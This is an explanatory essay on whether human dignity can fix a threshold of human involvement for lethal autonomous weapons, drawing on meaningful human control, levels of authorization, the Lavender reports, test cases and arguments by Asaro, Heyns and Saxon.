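# Can human dignity settle how much human involvement lethal targeting requires?

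## What is being asked, and the background to it

Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once a person has switched them on, pick out and attack targets without anyone choosing each one. Mines are a crude example, and armed forces are developing far more capable ones. One of the many objections to these weapons is that being killed by a machine violates human dignity, the worth that every human being has simply as a human being. Many philosophers, lawyers and campaigners hold this view, even for cases where the person was a lawful target and the machine made no mistake.

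The dignity objection raises a question of degree, because no autonomous weapon kills without any human contribution. Someone designs it, someone defines what it will attack, and someone sends it out. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, insists in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that a human always decides to launch the weapon, however people describe it. If dignity forbids killing by machine, how much must a human do for the killing to be no longer "by machine"? Is it enough for a commander to clear a mission, or must someone approve the kind of target, or every strike? An answer would supply a threshold, the least human involvement that makes a use of force acceptable. Without a threshold, the dignity objection might still be true, but it would be of little help to a commander,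 a weapons designer or a diplomat drafting a treaty.

### Autonomous weapon systems

On 4 September 2026, after more than a decade of talks, a UN expert group agreed by consensus on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group described such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage (apply force to) a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari examines the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

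Under the ICRC's definition, a human activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, movement or radar reflection, and it strikes when the measurements match a target profile, the set of sensor-readable features that stands for a target. This does not require artificial intelligence. Certain guns that shoot down incoming missiles already work this way. So do sensor-fused shells, which the British group Article 36 described in a briefing for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). A commander positions a search area shortly before launch, and the shell searches it for, say, the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine and hits the first object that matches. The commander chooses the place, the time and the kind of target, but not the specific vehicle.

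The word "capable" in the UN wording matters because the same weapon can be used with different degrees of human control. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a United States statement to the expert group, describes a missile that can recognise and attack tanks. American practice classes the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a particular tank and fires at it, but as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find tanks for itself. Read literally, a definition based on capability would cover the missile in both uses. That may suit a treaty about weapons, but the dignity objection is about killings, and whether a particular death came "by machine" depends on what people did on that occasion. The relevant case for dignity is therefore one in which the weapon, once activated, actually selects and engages the target without a human carrying out those steps.

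Sari adds that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the node that finds a candidate target, the node that confirms it and the node that fires may all change with circumstances, so nobody can necessarily say in advance which combination makes up the weapon system. Anyone who wants to know where in the process a human took part will face the same problem.

In 2025 the ICRC reported that armed forces generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and almost always with a human supervisor who could intervene. This may be changing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons being used on the battlefield. The dignity objection applies most clearly to weapons that target people. But the UN wording covers any strike that kills people,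 which would include an attack on a tank with its crew inside, and an account of dignity should apply to the crew too.

### Meaningful human control

Critics usually call the human involvement they want "meaningful human control". The phrase entered the debate through Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works to limit the harm weapons cause. Its *Killer Robots* (April 2013) criticised British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and held that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

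Article 36 replied that the ministers' promise needed to be more specific. With every autonomous weapon that anyone envisages, a human sets some parameters for the mission, and the group wrote that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control". It asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Under this standard, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why any object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

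In its November briefing Article 36 added a case that is still used in the debate. A person presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and has no other information. A human takes part in every attack, but nobody would seriously call this control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, base the standard on two premises. The first is that force applied by a machine with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable, and the second is that pressing the button in this way does not provide that control.

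These premises rule out the two extremes but leave most positions between them open, as Roff and Moyes admit. They explain that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that policymakers still have to work out what form of control is necessary, and they expect the choice of where to draw the line to be political. Dignity might help here, because a moral principle that established the purpose of control might also establish how much of it is enough. Article 36 made this connection in 2013, when it asked diplomats, without offering an answer, whether it is consistent with human dignity to base decisions to kill on broad parameters "applied mechanically without deliberative decision". A later Article 36 statement adopts an openly moral standard, calling for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack".

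There is also some confusion about what humans are supposed to control. Researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", so it could mean control over weapon systems, over how they select and strike targets, or over attacks. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that humans should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. A commander could meet that standard with much less control than Article 36 had in mind.

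Even what counts as one "attack" is unsettled. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several target objects, and Roff and Moyes concede that the law does not settle how close together those objects must be or how long an attack may last. The ICRC is stricter and treats each selection and engagement of a person or object as a separate attack. But it also holds that each of these attacks begins when a human activates the weapon. A single activation could therefore begin a dozen attacks, and control over each attack would not be the same as approval of each strike.

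### The rules of war that bear on the question

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. The ICRC's paper goes through the relevant rules, many of which are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

The principle of distinction allows parties to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians are immune from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. The law also protects fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. The principle of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The duty of precautions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target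 is lawful, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

Autonomous weapons make these duties harder to carry out, because the user does not know which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. In the ICRC's view, the user must therefore judge in advance whether every strike that might occur would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC (2026) has since repeated that this assessment is possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

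The rule of status-based targeting also causes particular trouble for arguments from dignity. It allows a party to a conflict to attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, without judging what each of them has done. A conscript who has never fired a shot is as lawful a target as a sniper, until he surrenders or is otherwise out of the fight. Proportionality does not protect him either, since it counts only harm to civilians and civilian objects. Whether soldiers may attack a civilian, by contrast, depends on his conduct and motive. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he does it to help the enemy, he is taking part in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he is doing so, but if he wants the weapons for personal gain, he keeps his protection.

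In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus gives the moral counterpart of the legal rule as just war theorists usually state it, which is that combatants have no moral claim against the enemy not to be killed intentionally. The law does not require a human rifleman to consider each enemy soldier as an individual before killing him. A claim that dignity requires a human to do this before a machine kills therefore needs some ground outside the law of targeting, and it may also condemn much ordinary soldiering.

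### What would be left if the weapon made no mistakes

Many objections to autonomous weapons depend on how well the machines perform. The ICRC, for instance, doubts that a weapon could tell a soldier who is laying down his rifle and raising his hands from one who is about to fire it, since the two movements may look alike to a sensor. A person can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds. This serious objection is part of the ICRC's case for a treaty ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but better engineering could, at least in principle, weaken it.

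In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019) distinguishes objections of this sort from two others. One concerns consequences, such as governments starting wars more readily because they risk fewer of their own soldiers. The other, which includes the dignity objection, is that humans ought to make decisions to kill, whatever machines can do. According to Sharkey, Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro would both oppose the weapons even if they met all the requirements of humanitarian law.

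Some of these critics' objections fail their own test. Heyns argues in part that the weapons would still make errors for which nobody could be held to account, but this would not apply to a weapon that made no errors. He also objects that the weapon reduces a person to "an object that has to be destroyed", who cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. Human Rights Watch likewise objects that machines cannot understand or respect the value of a life and that their algorithms reduce people to data points. Unlike the objection about errors, these objections, if sound, would apply even to a flawless weapon.

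Testing the dignity objection by itself therefore means assuming that the weapon always tells lawful targets from protected people, which most of its critics deny. Leveringhaus accepts this as a necessary idealisation but warns that it may not reflect the weapons militaries actually develop. Sharkey questions whether machines will ever be able to do this. The assumption is still useful because it separates concerns about dignity from concerns about accuracy. Someone who thinks a flawless weapon is unrealistic may well have a strong case against autonomous weapons, but that case is about error and supports whatever level of human involvement keeps errors down.

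### From dignity to a threshold

How could one get from a claim about dignity to a required amount of human involvement? Any such argument has to take roughly this form:

1. Dignity requires that a killing have some feature F.
2. F is present only if a human authorizes the killing at level L or finer.
3. So L is the threshold.

Human approval can cover a whole mission, a class of targets, or each individual strike. Which of these dignity requires depends on what it requires a human to know or decide. If dignity required someone to know when and where the death would occur, only approval of each strike would be enough, because users of autonomous weapons generally do not know this. If it required only that someone had chosen to attack targets of this kind, approval of the class would be enough.

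L has to be the coarsest level at which F can be present. If F can already be present when a human approves a class of targets, an argument that concludes that a human must approve every strike has a false second premise. The result is also only a minimum, because authorization at the right level makes F possible but doesn't guarantee it. A person who presses the button whenever the light comes on authorizes every strike, which is the finest level there is, yet hardly any feature that a defender of dignity would care about is present.

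The first premise may be too broad. If dignity requires F in every killing, it requires F of artillery crews and bomber pilots, and many killings that the laws of war allow may lack it. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too. A defender of the premise can accept that result and condemn the other weapons, or look for a reason why F matters only when a machine selects the target.

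The second premise can fail because F is available at a coarser level than its defenders suppose, or at no level. F may also be too vague for us to tell which level secures it. Two people might agree on every fact about a strike, agree that dignity requires F, and still disagree about whether approving a class of targets secures it. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the principle doesn't settle which option is right even when all the facts are known. Each section on a separate meaning of dignity puts a definite F into the argument and tests premises 1 and 2 on the same five cases.

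## Three levels at which a human can authorize killing

A threshold has to specify what a human approved and what the approval left to the machine. "Approve" here means that someone with authority over a particular use of force decides in favour of it. An engineer who loads target profiles at the factory affects who dies later, but she doesn't authorize a killing in this sense, because she doesn't know where, when or against whom anyone will use the weapon.

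### What the human approves at each level

Authorization is most specific at the engagement level, where a human approves a particular strike on a particular target. The approver does not have to be the person who releases the weapon. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes cruise missiles that fly great distances to targets that a human chain of command has already identified, selected and approved. Saxon also says that fighter pilots often just check that their bombs hold the right coordinates and then drop them. These pilots contribute little, but the killing is still authorized at the engagement level because an officer further up the chain approved that target.

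At the class level, a human approves a kind of target, usually together with an area and a period, and the system finds and strikes the instances. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a missile that patrols an area from the air and, in the Harpy's case, attacks enemy radars when they emit signals. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) reports that a later version, the Harpy NG, can search for up to nine hours with no human involvement after activation. Whoever launches a Harpy approves attacks on radars in the area without knowing which radar it will hit. Saxon concludes that the launch is the last human decision and that nobody makes a judgement about a target. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, disputed this in 2015, telling Saxon that a human always takes part in acquiring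 targets and that no current system had the loitering mode. Its own promotional material, however, described a Harpy that "loiters for many hours" and attacks radars autonomously.

At the mission level, a human approves an operation, with its area, time and purpose, and the system does the rest, including working out what kinds of thing to attack. It is harder to name a weapon that works this way. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher level intent and direction", and Amoroso and Tamburrini objected in 2021 that no existing or foreseeable weapon could do so. Mission-level authorization does not require real understanding, however, only software that can derive kinds of target from a stated purpose. The nearest equivalent in official policy is the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which commanders satisfy the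 requirement of meaningful human control when they plan the operation. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this might work for targets that planners know about in advance and can map, but they reject it for targets that turn up during the operation, because it places no restraint on the weapon after launch.

A commander who launches a Harpy normally approves both a mission and a class of targets. The level of a killing is therefore the most specific thing that any human approved. One way to find it is to ask what the approver did not know at the time. Someone who approves a cruise missile strike knows what the target is. Someone who launches a Harpy knows that the target will be a radar, but not which one, or exactly when or where it will be hit. With a purely mission-level system, the approver does not know even the kind of target.

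The boundary between the class and engagement levels is less sharp than these examples suggest. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe guided missiles that coordinate so that no two hit the same target. If a commander fires a salvo of them at a particular line of enemy tanks, each missile in some sense picks its own tank, but they hold that nobody would doubt that a human chose the targets. A 2012 US Defense Department directive similarly classifies as semi-autonomous weapons that engage only "specific target groups" selected by an operator. But Amoroso and Tamburrini consider the British Brimstone missile a borderline case. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator marks out. It cannot loiter, so an operator who fired it without being convinced that the box held valid targets would be wasting the missile. They conclude that the weapon in effect makes the targeting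 decision.

The order for the tank salvo refers to particular things ("those tanks"), while the order for the kill box refers to anything that fits a description ("tanks in that box"). The difference shrinks if the operator has just watched four tanks drive into the box and knows that nothing else is there. The distinction mattered in practice in Afghanistan, where an earlier Brimstone with only the autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement, and the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a human pick the target with a laser.

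### Noel Sharkey's five-level scale

The best-known scale of human control over weapons has five levels. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey adapted it from research on how people supervise machines. At the time he chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. Amanda Sharkey, who wrote on dignity and autonomous weapons, is a different author. The table compares his scale with the three levels of authorization.

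| Sharkey's level | What the human does | Sharkey's verdict | Level of authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal | Engagement |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Acceptable if the human really deliberates | Engagement |
| 3 | Must approve a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable | Engagement |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack | Unacceptable | Class or mission |
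| 5 | Takes no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Unacceptable | Class or mission |

The mapping is uneven because levels of authorization describe what a human approves, while Sharkey's levels mainly describe how a human and a program divide the work. He therefore has three levels for engagement-level authorization but only one for a weapon that nobody supervises, whether a commander approved "radars in this area" or "win control of this valley". Amoroso and Tamburrini reworded level 5 to cover a program that attacks on the basis of the "mission goals" set at the planning or activation stage, but those goals could also refer to either a class of targets or a mission.

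The table classes level 4 as class or mission authorization rather than engagement-level authorization. A human can see each target before the strike, but the strike goes ahead if the human does nothing, and doing nothing is a poor sign of approval. A supervisor who looks carefully at a target and lets the attack proceed has arguably approved it, while one who was looking at another screen hasn't, and the weapon behaves the same way in both cases. The only thing a human has certainly approved is whatever the commander approved at activation.

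Sharkey's verdicts also do not depend simply on how specific the authorization is. He rejects level 3, even though a human approves every strike, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and not look for information that contradicts it. He cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings, who tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. Sharkey thinks a short time to veto makes this worse. He blames such time pressure for an American Patriot missile system shooting down a British and an American aircraft in the Iraq war, killing three people.

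This draws on a distinction from psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Automatic thinking suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. In Sharkey's example, an observer sees a man firing a rifle and takes him for an enemy, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control therefore include full awareness of the target area, active mental participation, enough time to deliberate and a means of stopping the attack.

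The Cummings experiment is evidence about mistakes, so it would give a defender of dignity no reason to reject level 3 if the computer were always right. To reject it even then, the defender would have to hold that attention matters for its own sake.

### What counts as one attack

Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over "individual attacks", which sounds like a demand for engagement-level authorization, but that depends on what counts as one attack. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, which the Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* quotes, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition gives no way to count attacks. According to a compilation of case law by the Case Matrix Network, the ICRC's commentary on the protocol treats the word as a technical term for a specific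 military operation limited in time and place, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined an attack as a course of conduct that involves acts of violence. Either description could include many strikes.

Roff and Moyes nevertheless chose the attack as their unit because they infer from the legal duty of precautions that humans must exercise judgement in each attack, at the lowest level where the law requires it. In their view, approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

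Suppose a commander sends out a drone with four missiles and orders it to destroy any radar along a 50-kilometre front, and it destroys four radars over six hours. If the four strikes count as a single attack, the commander's one decision could satisfy the requirement. If the same strikes count as four attacks, the drone has moved from one attack to the next three times without an order, which Roff and Moyes forbid.

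Roff and Moyes foresaw the difficulty. They worried that autonomous weapons would encourage armed forces to stretch the idea of an attack over ever larger areas and longer periods, until commanders could no longer predict what would happen. They propose to resist this by requiring meaningful human control. But that requirement applies to attacks, so it cannot determine how large an attack may be without an independent standard. Their standard seems to be that an attack may extend only as far as the commander knows the circumstances well enough to foresee the results. This sensible standard clearly excludes a broad mission, but it does not settle whether authorization must be class-level or engagement-level, because a commander might foresee the results of a search for radars in an empty desert very well.

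Dignity also has to be assessed for a smaller unit than the law uses, because it belongs to each person killed, and a single strike can kill ten soldiers. An officer who approves the bombing of a barracks has authorized a particular strike on a particular target, which is the most specific level of authorization, but may know nothing about any individual inside. Below, a "strike" is one application of force to one target, and each test case is about particular deaths.

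### More approvals can mean less attention

Whether a human authorizes strikes singly or in bulk is separate from how carefully the human considers them. In an invented example, two officers receive the same list of 40 targets. The first studies the whole list for 30 minutes, an average of 45 seconds per target, and clears all 40 strikes with one signature. The second receives the targets one at a time and approves each after 20 seconds. The second officer makes 40 decisions but gives the targets less than half as much attention as the first.

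The totals do not show which officer did better. The first may have spent 25 of the 30 minutes on the three hardest targets and skimmed the rest. The first officer might instead approve a class of target, such as armoured vehicles in a given area, and the weapon then makes 40 strikes. The officer may think hard for half an hour about the area, the weapon and the kind of target, but none of that time goes to any particular vehicle or crew, since nobody yet knows which ones will turn up. So it matters what the officer thinks about, as well as for how long. Other people's work may matter too. If analysts spent a day on each file before it reached the second officer, that officer's 20 seconds were only the last step in a long human process.

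Any argument that tries to derive a threshold from dignity relies on the assumption that if a human must authorize a killing at some level, authorizing it at any finer level is at least as good. If dignity requires attention, that assumption may be false, because a careful decision about a group can involve more attention than a hurried one about a person. A defender could repair the argument by requiring both a level and a minimum standard of attention, much as Sharkey does with his conditions.

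There are reports of hurried approval in practice. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, reported for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system with little human oversight to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The report drew on six Israeli intelligence officers, according to GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). They said the system, Lavender, had flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The 20 seconds were for making sure the target was male, according to a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced. Officers did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had picked someone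 or look at the raw intelligence. The sources also mentioned an internal assessment that about one identification in ten was wrong, but no independent auditor has confirmed the figure.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed much of this in a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and officers to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for every target. In a later public explanation, the IDF added that operational commanders approve strikes and that its procedures do not allow strikes "on a category basis"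 without assessing each one individually. In the terms used here, the IDF claims to require engagement-level authorization and to forbid class-level authorization.

The two accounts could both be accurate, because the army describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. A rule that someone must assess each strike individually allows a 20-second assessment, and the army's statement to the Guardian gives no figure for how long one takes. If both accounts are accurate, people died in strikes that were authorized at the finest level but received almost none of the attention that critics of autonomous weapons want such authorization to secure. If the analysts did their checks as carefully as the army says, the 20-second figure understates the human work. Outsiders cannot tell from the published statements which is nearer the truth.

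Ben Daniel argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. The article appeared in a magazine that has long criticised the war, and its claim goes well beyond what the 20-second reports establish. But whatever one thinks of the war, a large number of separate approvals can look like careful judgement without being it. GreatReporter likewise concludes that having an approval stage does not show whether officers scrutinise targets or routinely endorse them.

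One officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours. At 30 minutes each, the work would take 18,500 hours, or 77 officers working eight hours a day for a month. That is a lot of work, but a large army could do it, so short approvals are at least partly a choice about staff and speed.

None of this makes Lavender an autonomous weapon. As GreatReporter points out, software that suggests a target is different from a weapon that fires without a human decision, and both the army and its critics say a human approved the strikes. But the reports cast doubt on the idea that human approval of each strike is enough to protect dignity.

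### Five test cases

The five cases below are invented, though several have real parallels. In all of them, the people who die are enemy combatants whom the law allows soldiers to attack, none is wounded or surrendering, and the weapon works as its makers intended.

(a) *The cleared mission.* A commander orders a group of armed drones to stop an enemy battalion from crossing a valley during the next 12 hours. The drones' software calculates that destroying a bridge and killing the engineers repairing it will stop the battalion, and the drones kill the engineers. The commander set the area, the time and the purpose, but nobody had approved engineers or bridges as targets.

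(b) *The approved class of persons.* A commander approves attacks on any armed soldier in enemy uniform who enters a closed strip of land during one night. Later that night, the system detects a soldier who fits this description and shoots him. Saxon reports that South Korea and Israel have placed weapons on their borders that can detect approaching soldiers or infiltrators with sensors and respond with lethal force. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, one of the South Korean models can reportedly operate fully autonomously.

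(c) *The hurried approval.* A program proposes a man as a target, and an officer checks one detail and approves the strike after 20 seconds. This resembles what the officers in Gaza described, except that here the program identifies the man correctly. The officer authorizes the killing at the engagement level but gives it very little attention.

(d) *The named person.* Officers study the file of one enemy commander for several days and decide that he should die. They load his description into a loitering weapon, which recognises him two weeks later and strikes without further approval. This is narrower than class-level authorization because only one man fits the description, but it falls short of the engagement level because nobody approves the time, place or circumstances of the strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that humans make the real decision when they plan an attack on a known target,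 but still want an operator to confirm that nothing has since happened to make the attack unlawful. The nearest real parallel is a system called Where's Daddy?, which, according to The Conversation, reportedly tracks people identified by Lavender and alerts the Israeli military when they return home. The parallel is only partial, because in the reports software picks out the people and the military receives an alert before any strike.

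(e) *The radar and its crew.* A commander launches a Harpy-like weapon to destroy enemy radars in an area. The weapon finds and destroys one, killing the three soldiers operating it. She authorized the attack at the class level, as in case (b), but the target profile describes only radar signals. She may well have expected a crew, but neither she nor the weapon picked out any of the three as a target.

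## Dignity as having a person weigh one's death

On one reading of dignity, nobody may kill a person unless some human being has first considered whether that person should die. A machine may be able to recognize an enemy uniform, but it cannot consider whether to kill the man wearing it. If no human considered it either, the killing wronged him, even if the law allowed it. On this reading, the feature F that dignity requires of every killing is that a human first considered whether the person should die.

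Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, and Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, both defend this view, Asaro as a philosopher and Heyns as a human rights lawyer. Their arguments differ in detail but have five steps in common:

1. Killing is grave and irreversible, so there must be a good reason for each person's death.
2. Only someone who understands what a life is worth can judge whether a reason is good enough.
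3. Machines do not understand this.
4. People may kill only if they use their own judgement, so they cannot hand the power to kill to something that has no judgement.
5. A human must therefore make the decision to kill.

Asaro defended step 1 in a 2014 talk, which Saxon describes. He argued that people deserve respect before anyone deprives them of their rights, and that because death is irrevocable, they deserve a valid reason for it. Saxon objects that soldiers have never owed their enemies a reason and that the law does not require one. He is right about the law, but step 1 survives if it only requires that a good reason exist, whether or not the victim hears it. Status-based targeting is a bigger problem. If being an enemy combatant is a good enough reason for someone's death, there is nothing left to weigh once a flawless weapon has established that status. Step 1 therefore has to mean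 that status alone is not a sufficient reason.

Heyns supports steps 2 and 3 with a comparison to courts. He thinks that even if a computer wrote rulings that lawyers could not tell apart from a human judge's, we would refuse to let it dispense justice, because a human has to make the value judgements. He admits that some humans also have no sense of what a life is worth, but claims that machines by their nature can never have one. The philosopher Patrick Lin questions this approach in Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015), adapted from his testimony to a UN meeting. Nobody expects a bullet, a guided missile or a dog to respect the person it attacks, because none of them is capable of it, and Lin thinks it may be a category mistake to expect it of an autonomous weapon. Asaro and Heyns could answer that nobody lets a bullet decide whom to hit, but this assumes that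 an autonomous weapon makes its own decision rather than just carrying out the commander's.

Step 4 comes from Asaro's argument, which Heyns takes up, that humans have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds, and nobody can delegate a power he doesn't have. This rules out switching on a weapon without thinking, but a commander who spends a day considering the area, the enemy and the weapon before launching it has applied his mind. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make a similar point against Asaro in *Programmed to Obey*, although they too want meaningful human control. They write that if people program and deploy a weapon to carry out a lawful attack on a lawful target, it isn't clear what morally distinguishes their decision from that of a soldier on the battlefield.

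So even if all five steps are sound, they show only that a human must make "the decision to kill". That phrase could mean a decision about this man or about the operation in which he died.

### What each author requires of the human

Asaro comes closest to demanding a human decision about each death. He argues that the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. From this he derives a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force independently of human judgements about whether the force is legitimate in each case. Kahn (2022) quotes his conclusion that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". This seems to require a person to authorize each engagement, but if a "case" is a whole attack, one human judgement at launch could cover every strike that follows.

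Heyns asks for less. He holds that a human must deliberate "somewhere in the decision-making loop", but not necessarily about every release of force. Someone has to take the time to "sign off" on the conclusion that force is necessary, as far as possible in the particular case. He thinks humans could have meaningful control even if they only programmed the weapon and could override it, provided events did not move too fast for them to do so.

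Other passages in the same article suggest a stricter standard. Heyns objects that anyone who activates a fully autonomous weapon decides to kill people in advance and in the abstract, without a full picture of the situation in which the weapon will fire. He adds that every decision to use deadly force crosses a new threshold, because each life has unique value. This objection applies to nearly every class-level authorization, since the commander does not know who will turn up. Yet the requirement that a person deliberate somewhere in the loop would allow many of them. One could reconcile the two by saying that a human override makes up for the abstractness of the original decision, but the justification would then rest on the override, and the person who holds it may never weigh anything.

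Shany and Shereshevsky want a human operator to be able to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. Decisions that people make when they design or launch the weapon do not count. They argue that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, and that this freedom to decline is part of human dignity. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they hold that people live with dignity when they are at least part authors of their own lives. Being able to refuse keeps the soldier an author of what he does and lets the person in his sights believe that his fate is still open, so both lose something when nobody can refuse.

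This requirement is clearer than Asaro's or Heyns's, but it replaces F with something else. Shany and Shereshevsky care about the power to say no, whether a soldier uses it out of compassion or on a whim. An operator could have this power over a hundred strikes without weighing any of them.

### Saxon and the dignity of the person who decides

Saxon thinks Asaro is wrong about whose dignity autonomous weapons violate, because a lawful killing by such a weapon does not violate the dignity of the person it kills. He argues that dignity depends on how and why someone is treated, not on "who or what is treating us". He adds that international courts usually deal with killing and with attacks on dignity separately. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for example, held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the courts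 were defining criminal offences and treaty rights, and a killing can be wrong in ways that no particular offence covers. But it does count against the claim that existing law already recognises the wrong Asaro describes.

Saxon thinks the wrong is done to the living, above all to the people who should have made the decision. He argues that humans develop judgement by reflecting on important experiences, and that deciding whether to kill is among the most important. If machines take over these decisions, soldiers and officials will gradually lose the ability to make them. Autonomous warfare will also be too fast for people to follow a machine's faulty reasoning as it develops, or to step in. Saxon does not object to autopilots, because they follow mechanical rules that need little thought, whereas killing requires people to apply principles that sometimes contradict each other. He accepts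 that autonomous weapons might spare soldiers the anguish of such decisions, and that insisting on human ones may lead to more deaths, but he thinks people should still decide except in extraordinary circumstances.

Saxon's account avoids the problem that the law gives an enemy combatant no right to individual consideration, since it isn't about the combatant. But it makes a threshold for individual strikes harder to find, because people lose the habit of judgement over years and no single death shows whether they are losing it. A staff that argues for days about which class of targets to approve may preserve its moral judgement better than an officer who approves single strikes all day at 20 seconds each. Saxon's worry about speed supports having a human who can follow events and intervene, but it doesn't show that the human must approve each strike.

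### A case in which dignity did settle the level

In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the mandatory sentence for first-degree murder. The case is the best legal precedent for Asaro's position, because the decision was based on the view that respect for a person the state proposes to kill rules out sentencing that person merely as a member of a class.

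According to Oyez, a website about the Court's cases, the Court found three faults in the law: the public had rejected mandatory death sentences, juries had no standards for deciding which murderers would live, and nobody could consider the individual defendant's character and record before the sentence took effect. The official summary of the decision bases this last point on the respect for human dignity that underlies the Eighth Amendment, the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments, and states that the law treated convicted people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". Oyez quotes the Court's own phrase as "the fundamental respect for humanity". Only three of the nine justices signed the lead opinion, though two others agreed that the law was unconstitutional.

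The legislature of North Carolina had given what this report calls class-level authorization. Its members were human beings who had presumably thought about which crimes deserved death, but their decision wasn't enough, because someone also had to consider each offender and the circumstances of his offence. So we can use a principle of dignity to choose between levels of authorization, and this case challenges the view that dignity is always too vague for that.

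Heyns relies on the same comparison. He notes that people widely regard laws that order judges to impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria as violating the right to life. An autonomous weapon, he argues, likewise responds generically, without considering the circumstances of each case.

But the reasoning in *Woodson* rules out more than killing by machines. Every defendant in North Carolina had a trial, at which a human jury carefully examined the evidence and decided whether that defendant had committed first-degree murder. The jurors could decide whether a person belonged to that class, but not that someone who belonged to it should nevertheless live. If dignity required the same discretion in war, it would be wrong for a human soldier to check that a man is an enemy combatant and then shoot him for that reason alone, as the law of war allows.

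There are good reasons to think the requirement does not fully carry over to war. A death sentence is a punishment, so what the offender did and what sort of person he is bear on whether he deserves it. Soldiers do not kill enemy combatants as punishment, and a conscript's character has no bearing on whether attacking his trench will win the battle. A condemned prisoner is also in custody and can do no immediate harm, so there is plenty of time to consider him. Heyns acknowledges that war differs from the courtroom because it involves responding to an emergency.

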